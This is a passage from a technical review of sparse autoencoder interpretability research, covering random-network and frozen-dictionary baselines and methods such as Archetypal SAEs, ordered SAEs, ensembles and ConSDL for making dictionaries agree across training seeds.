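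SAEs trained on the chess network extracted considerably more of this structure than SAEs trained on a version with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its meaningful concepts are usually rare, so the sparse structure of text lines up with meaning even before a network processes it. Useful chess concepts, by contrast, can be common. Another likely reason is that a random network can pass on the current move but has not learned to track the position. For example, whether a knight is on f3 depends on every move since it arrived there.

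Unlike coverage, agreement between seeds doesn't require a list of facts chosen in advance, which nobody has for a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Many latents from the random network still had high detection scores. But a much smaller share recurred in nearly every run than for the trained network, and most recurred in almost none. This held over a wide range of matching thresholds.

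Single-token latents fail to recur even though every run has the same tokens to find, possibly because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. Each latent would then have to represent several tokens, and since random embeddings have no natural groupings, each run could group the tokens differently. If this is right, a dictionary with more latents than tokens might recur well even on a random network. Agreement between seeds would then need the same random-network control as explanation scores.

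### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens in the ordinary way and in three restricted ways:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder vector at its random starting direction, while the encoder learns normally.
- The frozen encoder keeps every encoder row at its random starting value. Training can still adjust the activation thresholds and the decoder.
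- The soft-frozen decoder lets each decoder vector turn, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. After each step, the training code moves any vector that has gone too far back to the limit. The encoder learns normally.

They drew the random vectors either uniformly from all directions or from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Vectors from the second distribution point more often in the directions where the activations vary most.

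The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| | Explained variance | Explanation score | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, data covariance | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
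| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.43 | – | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.48 | 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The explanation scores are detection accuracies from one run with 200 latents per SAE, and the other columns are averages over three seeds. Probing trains a classifier on the latent or latents that best separate two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing would score 0.5 on both detection and probing.

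Causal editing uses the RAVEL test described earlier. For example, it replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan. A learned mask determines which latents to replace. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

### Whether the baselines match full training

The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on explanations (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, no single baseline matches full training on every metric. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse on editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing.

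Fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, which covered two SAE types, three model layers and five versions of the baselines. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, a difference that is not significant is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

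**Reconstruction.** The frozen decoder falls well short here, at 0.57 for BatchTopK and 0.58 for JumpReLU, compared with 0.85 after full training. Even these scores are less impressive than they look, because a large random dictionary can reconstruct anything to some extent. For any given input, take the 160 of 73,728 random directions that lie closest to it. Their squared cosine similarities with the input add up to about S = 0.69. If each latent fires in proportion to its similarity, with one common scale, the sum explains

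$$\frac{S}{1+S} \approx 0.41$$

of the variance. The frozen decoder with uniform directions reached 0.43, so its trained encoder added almost nothing. An explained variance of 0.4 is therefore a more sensible zero point than 0 for a dictionary of this size.

Explanation and probing scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, so good scores in those cases do not show that random latents are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline, and it does much worse on explanations. Only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averages 0.90.

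On probing, the frozen encoder scores 0.64 against 0.72 for full training, keeping only about 62% of the gain over chance (0.5). The frozen decoder keeps about 87%. Its gap of 0.03 from full training is not statistically significant, and Chanin found that scores in SAEBench, which supplies this probing test, vary more than researchers had assumed when one re-evaluates the same SAE with a new seed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute part of the baselines' success to selection, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. That is a good reason to distrust a high probing score. When the probe used the best five latents instead of one, the gap between full training and the best baseline widened in five of six settings.

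**Editing.** An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails on the target fact but preserves all the others. On layer 12 of Gemma, full training scores 0.22 above that baseline. The soft-frozen decoder gains slightly more than full training, the frozen encoder gains about two-thirds as much as full training, and the frozen decoder gains about a quarter as much.

The near ties at the other two sites are not evidence that random dictionaries are as good as learned ones, because the editing test barely separates a working SAE from a broken one there. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, and all the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama had collapsed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, and it still scored 0.485.

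The mask is another reason to be cautious about layer 12. RAVEL's mask is trained to select which latents to replace, so the benchmark tests whether replacing some set of latents can produce the edit. A random dictionary may pass this test by using many latents, none of which represents a country.

### How far a soft-frozen vector can turn

The claim that random baselines match full training on editing therefore depends on the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its vectors remain essentially random. They calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting vectors lying within the 0.8 limit of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so almost certainly no latent can turn far enough to point exactly at the feature.

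That calculation is correct, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. Suppose a starting vector has cosine similarity c with a target direction, and the vector may turn until its similarity with its starting direction falls to τ. Turning straight toward the target raises the similarity to

$$\tau c + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\,\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

By the approximation used earlier for chance agreement, the closest of 73,728 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with any given target. With τ = 0.8, it can reach

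$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.995 \approx 0.68$$

This is almost 0.7, the threshold at which researchers usually count two latents as the same. (The more exact starting value of 0.09 gives 0.67.) A vector that starts at a right angle to the target can still reach 0.60, so nearly every latent in the dictionary can move about this close to the target, not only the one that starts closest.

Several latents together can match the target more closely than one can. If four vectors each have a similarity of 0.60 with the target and their other components are unrelated, those components partly cancel, and the sum has a similarity of 0.83. An average token activates 160 latents, so the SAE can form many such combinations.

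Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The third column below applies the formula to the closest starting vector, and the last three give the measured scores for BatchTopK:

| Lowest similarity to the start | Largest turn | Highest similarity to a given target | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen, uniform) | 0° | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
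| 0.95 | 18° | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | Any | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

They point out that probing and editing change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. But the largest change comes between no movement and a turn of 18°, which raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and brings the editing score most of the way to its fully trained value. A similarity of 0.41 is low by the usual matching standard, but it is about 20 standard deviations above that of a random direction, so these SAEs have learned a good deal about which directions to use.

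On probing, however, the soft-frozen decoders score no better than the fully frozen one, probably because probing depends on the encoder, which was fully trainable in every row.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues designed the soft-frozen decoder after noticing that the decoder vectors of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE moved little early in training. After 5% of the training steps, explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most vectors were still close to their starting directions. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and similarities to the starting directions clustered near 0.8.

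They suggest that SAEs may be in a lazy-training regime, in which training lowers the loss through small adjustments to random starting weights. The encoder would then mainly select useful combinations from a nearly random dictionary, and the SAE would not need to discover the network's features. They present this as an unconfirmed hypothesis.

The hypothesis fits the early part of training, though a 37° turn is not a small adjustment. It also fits Liu's finding that decoders from different seeds keep becoming more alike long after reconstruction stops improving.

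It is much less plausible for a finished SAE, because latents from different seeds match too well. Soft-frozen latents have a similarity of at most about 0.68 with a feature, so by the c² estimate from the previous section, they would typically match across seeds at no more than 0.46. To match at 0.7, both latents need a similarity of about 0.84 with the feature, which means turning at least 51° from where they started.

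On the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 48% of the latents in TopK SAEs of similar size were stable across seeds. So nearly half of the decoder vectors in such a dictionary have probably moved well beyond the soft-frozen limit. Those SAEs had a different activation function and probably more training, so this doesn't rule out lazy training in every SAE. Matching latents between soft-frozen dictionaries trained from different seeds would test the argument directly, since these dictionaries should agree much less than fully trained ones.

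### What each comparison can rule out

The baselines randomize different things, so a tie with one of them undermines a different claim in each case:

| Baseline | What training still shapes | If a real SAE only ties, its score is not evidence that |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | The whole SAE | The network learned the feature |
| Fresh noise for each token | The network and the SAE | Latents respond to the text |
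| Frozen decoder | The encoder | Decoder vectors point in learned directions |
| Frozen encoder | The thresholds and the decoder | Latents learned when to fire |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and decoder directions within 37° | Decoder vectors had to move far from their starting directions |

A tie with a random baseline does not prove that the features are meaningless. A trained network and a random one can both have a latent for "papers", and the trained network may use its latent while the random one does not. Beating a baseline is also limited evidence. In the compass example, dictionaries A and B would beat a random dictionary by the same margin, so the comparison could not favour either.

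Frozen baselines cannot replace random networks, because a frozen SAE is still applied to a trained network. If random directions score well on a trained network, the information may be easy to read from its activations without a learned dictionary. If they also score well on a random network, the information was probably already in the text. Running both comparisons would show which explanation fits a given score, but the two studies used different models and measures of interpretability.

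### Replies from defenders of SAEs

The first version of Heap and colleagues' paper, released in 2025, was titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", and it prompted a debate about whether SAE research had gone wrong. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the random networks scored well because single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain, and noted that all three sampled latents from a random network were of this type. The later entropy measurements support this argument.

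The same commenter mentioned a latent that tracks a token's position in the text, and said that an SAE trained on a random network would have nothing like it. This may depend on the architecture. Even with random weights, GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position to the token embeddings, so an SAE trained on a random GPT-2 might still find position latents.

Another reply blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that latents from random networks would be much worse than those from real language models. A third participant was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. This concedes more than the other replies, because a latent for Arabic script may describe the text accurately, but it does not show what the model learned if a random network would yield the same latent.

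Both teams now make narrower claims, close to the defenders' position. Heap and colleagues changed their title to one about metrics, and they state that they do not claim SAEs capture nothing extra from trained transformers. Korznikov and colleagues concluded in an earlier abstract that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised paper, they conclude only that current metrics are not enough to certify a meaningful decomposition, and they describe the paper as a critique of evaluation methods.

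The remaining disagreement is mostly about what evidence researchers should have to provide. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design, with the same data and settings, and comparing them with the design on every metric used to support it. They advise using several seeds and interpreting each gap between the design and a baseline separately, rather than giving one overall pass or fail. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so adding the three baselines would quadruple the GPU time for a single training run.

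## Training for dictionaries that agree across seeds

Two SAEs trained from the same seed, on the same data in the same order, should agree perfectly, but their agreement is not evidence about the network. Any method that raises agreement could likewise do so partly by giving every run the same bias. In the compass example, a small reward for having a latent that points north would make every run learn dictionary A, but we would have no more reason than before to think that the network represents north rather than northeast.

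A rise in agreement is better evidence if the method also recovers known features more accurately, or if the rise disappears on a random network. Unless stated otherwise, agreement below means the average cosine similarity of decoder vectors under the best one-to-one matching.

### Keeping decoder vectors close to the data

Ordinary training lets a decoder vector point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each one to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the data. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would take too much computation, so they first use k-means clustering to summarize the data as 32,000 cluster centers. The dictionary is then

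$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Here the rows of C are the centers, each row of W holds one latent's weights, and Λ is a small correction that lets vectors leave the hull slightly. Training adjusts W and Λ but not C.

On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, this raised agreement across seeds from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance stayed at about 0.89. The comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because about 200 latents were active on each input, and TopK runs tend to agree poorly when k is that high.

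Shared bias may also contribute to the agreement across seeds. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ at zero, so latent 17 starts at the 17th center. If the runs also share one set of centers, they all start from the same dictionary regardless of seed, much like the Gemma Scope SAEs. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for each SAE would remove this advantage.

The best evidence that the constraint finds real structure is a test with known objects. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, ran them through four vision models and trained SAEs with exactly one latent per kind of object. The best latent for each object detected it with an average accuracy of 0.94–0.96 in archetypal SAEs and 0.81–0.83 in TopK SAEs. K-means alone scored about 0.77, so the centers do not explain the gain. However, these dictionaries had only 9 to 20 latents.

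Another of their tests is less convincing. Archetypal vectors aligned better with the weights that a network's final layer uses to recognize each class (0.50 against 0.29 for the widest dictionaries on one model). But those weights often resemble the average activation for the class, so the test favours a dictionary made of averages.

The method has not transferred well to text. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on language-model activations, and Choi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they could not get stable results.

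### Constraining the encoder

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The decoder vectors have a fixed length, so the penalty affects only the encoder. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that pass the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%.

However, about 90% of the latents collapsed to zero. With k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained active, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage, from at most 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same ones.

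They also report that steering the model with a latent changed the text in the expected way in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 regularized latents they sampled, which had no valid explanation. Counting them as failures would lower it to 8.0%.

*Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder vector to equal 1. It reports a higher average nearest-neighbour similarity between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The constraint rules out many combinations of encoder and decoder, but equally good dictionaries can still both satisfy it, as compass dictionaries A and B do.

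### Ordering the latents

A Matryoshka SAE requires a few nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend this to every possible portion:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert^2$$

Here x̂_ℓ is the reconstruction from only the first ℓ latents, and p_ℓ is its weight. The first latent contributes to every term, so training favours putting a common feature there. Wang, Quach and colleagues prove that if sparse data have a unique dictionary, the best solution under this loss lists the true features from most to least frequent. The spark condition and perfect reconstruction already make the dictionary unique, so the new loss adds only the order. One-to-one matching ignores order, so the theorem doesn't explain why matched latents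 should agree better.

They did agree better on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions:

| | Match to true features | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka, fixed portions | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Ordered | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The c² estimate from the section on synthetic data can help show whether runs agree because of recovery or shared bias. For the ordered SAE, 0.81² is 0.66, which equals the measured agreement, so the runs seem to agree because they found the same features. For the ordinary SAE, 0.48² is only 0.23, so most of its agreement must come from chance and shared errors. But the ordered SAE's advantage depends on the data. In a second test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs agreed only about as well as the best alternatives.

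On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the ordered SAE's early latents agreed better between seeds than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen portions. This advantage held for the first 1,024 latents but was gone by the first 2,048, and over the whole dictionary both Matryoshka versions agreed better than the ordered SAE. Ordered training also takes more compute, and the ordered SAE reconstructed slightly worse.

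Dictionaries can agree because they share starting weights. Wang, Quach and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M from the same seed but on different text collections. Their agreement reached 0.8 over the full dictionary, well above that of pairs with different seeds. The researchers suspect that the later latents barely moved from their starting weights. If so, someone who kept the seed fixed might wrongly conclude that the dictionary hardly depends on the training text.

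Another kind of nesting trains one dictionary to reconstruct its input at several sparsity levels. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 at an L0 of 64. Compared with ordinary TopK, it reduced the share of unstable latents from 9.8% to 2.8% and raised the stable share from 52% to 72%. Explained variance fell slightly, from 0.892 to 0.876.

### Combining several runs

Mutual feature regularization, which Marks, Paren and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar latents. The idea is that a feature found by several SAEs is more likely to be real. But the SAEs are not trained independently, so the regularization causes some of their agreement. A fair test would be to train two groups separately and compare a dictionary from each.

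Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) instead combine independently initialized SAEs into an ensemble. The simplest version, naive bagging, keeps every latent from every run, including duplicates and latents found only once. This raises nearest-neighbour agreement because there are more candidates to match. A latent with a 30% chance of recurring in one run has a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of a match in an ensemble of eight, although no individual run is more reliable.

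Gerasimov and colleagues select from the combined latents:

1. Train several SAEs from different seeds.
2. Go through their decoder vectors one by one, adding each to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a vector already there is 0.7 or more.
3. Estimate how often each pooled vector recurs across the source SAEs.
4. Use the 16,384 most recurrent vectors to start a new SAE.
5. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

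The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one given the same extra training, and it had far fewer unstable latents. Its best single latents were slightly better at detecting labelled concepts (0.673 against 0.656) and its explanations scored higher (0.850 against 0.818), though it did slightly worse on Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. The main drawback is having to train the source SAEs, each on a billion tokens, although a modest number of them was enough.

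Selecting latents because they recur guarantees a high recurrence score at the start, so that score alone is weak evidence. The reconstruction results are more informative. After the brief training, an SAE initialized from the least recurrent vectors reconstructed activations worse than one initialized from random weights, so recurrent directions seem more useful for reconstruction.

Pooling still doesn't resolve every ambiguity. Suppose some compass runs learn dictionary A and others learn B. Each latent in B has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a latent in A, so if the first run learned A, the procedure discards all of B as duplicates. Every latent in A then counts as fully recurrent, because it also has a match in the runs that learned B. Processing the runs in a different order could produce B instead, with the same perfect score. Building two pools from separate sets of runs and matching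 the resulting SAEs at a stricter threshold would show how often this happens.

### Solving for each input's activations

An ordinary encoder estimates all activations in one step. Choi and colleagues suspect that its errors mislead the decoder and send different runs toward different dictionaries. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For every batch of inputs, it does the following:

1. Find nonnegative activations a for each input x that minimize

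$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_d\, a - b_d \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

2. Keep the set of active latents fixed and adjust their activations to minimize the reconstruction error alone, which corrects the shrinkage caused by the penalty.
3. For each active latent, find the most similar latent active on the same input, and add a penalty if their cosine similarity exceeds a set margin.
4. Hold the activations fixed, update the decoder to lower the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty, and rescale its vectors to length 1.

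The first step uses FISTA, an iterative algorithm that starts with all activations at zero. Each iteration adjusts the activations to reduce the error, subtracts a little for the sparsity penalty and sets negative values to zero. Suppose two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the input is exactly the first latent's vector. With no biases, a tied ReLU encoder gives activations of 1 and 0.6, although the second latent should be off. With λ = 0.1, FISTA converges to 0.9 and 0, because the first latent already accounts for nearly all of the input. The second step then raises 0.9 to 1.

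Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE in 36 configurations, covering two vision models, two language models, three widths and three sparsity levels. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the data order. Activation agreement is the average correlation between the activations of matched latents, and usable latents are neither dead nor duplicates:

| | Dictionary agreement | Activation agreement | Usable latents |
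|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

The iSAE is a TopK variant that allows negative activations and discourages different sets of activations from producing nearly the same reconstruction.

ConSDL's average lead over the best alternative on dictionary agreement is only 1.9%, and on Pythia-160M it is 0.8% behind. A lead this small could come from tuning, because the team chose the sparsity penalty for ConSDL and ReLU partly to maximize dictionary agreement, but set k for the TopK-style SAEs directly from the target sparsity. ConSDL's 13.3% lead on activation agreement is more convincing.

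The section on matching mentioned a version of ConSDL whose duplicates inflated its agreement. The full ablation, with 12,288 latents, covers a language model as well:

| Version of ConSDL | CLIP agreement | CLIP duplicates | Pythia agreement | Pythia duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 |
| With adjusted activations | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 |
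| Full method | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

On both models, a version with thousands of duplicates scored highest. Removing near-duplicates lowered its score to 0.78 on CLIP and 0.79 on Pythia, about the same as the full method's. The ablation also shows that solving for each input separately is not enough, since most latents on Pythia died unless the method also corrected for shrinkage.

ConSDL seems to find real structure when its assumptions hold. It recovered nearly all the known features in synthetic tests, where the data were sums of a few directions, as the method assumes. Agreement is lower on real activations. Higher agreement also does not rule out the possibility, raised in the first section, that a stronger algorithm might recover features the network cannot access.

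ConSDL dictionaries depend less on the seed but, in one respect, more on the chosen width and sparsity. In a narrow ConSDL dictionary for CLIP, one latent responded to golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as wide, with a higher L0, had six related latents for features such as fur, tails and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes. Across the four models, 45–55% of ConSDL's consistent latents had several counterparts in the wider dictionary, compared with 12–37% for ReLU.

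With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, training with this method takes about 10 times as long per token as training with TopK, and computing activations after training takes about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, so it is unclear whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

### Reading neurons instead

Another way to avoid dependence on the SAE's seed is to study the network's neurons directly instead of training an SAE. The late-2026 work by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap, described in the first section, suggests that many individual neurons in language models are readable enough for this. Two researchers examining the same network would then start from the same list of units.

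This agreement is automatic, as it is when the seed is fixed, and even a network with random weights has a fixed list of neurons. The better argument for neurons is that an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, which makes them distinct units in the network's computation. That argument does not apply to the residual stream, because its axes are arbitrary.

The seed used to train the network also remains a source of variation. Bricken and colleagues compared two separately trained one-layer language models and found that SAE latents matched across the models better than neurons did. The recent claims concern much larger models, so the comparison would need repeating on two training runs of a current architecture.
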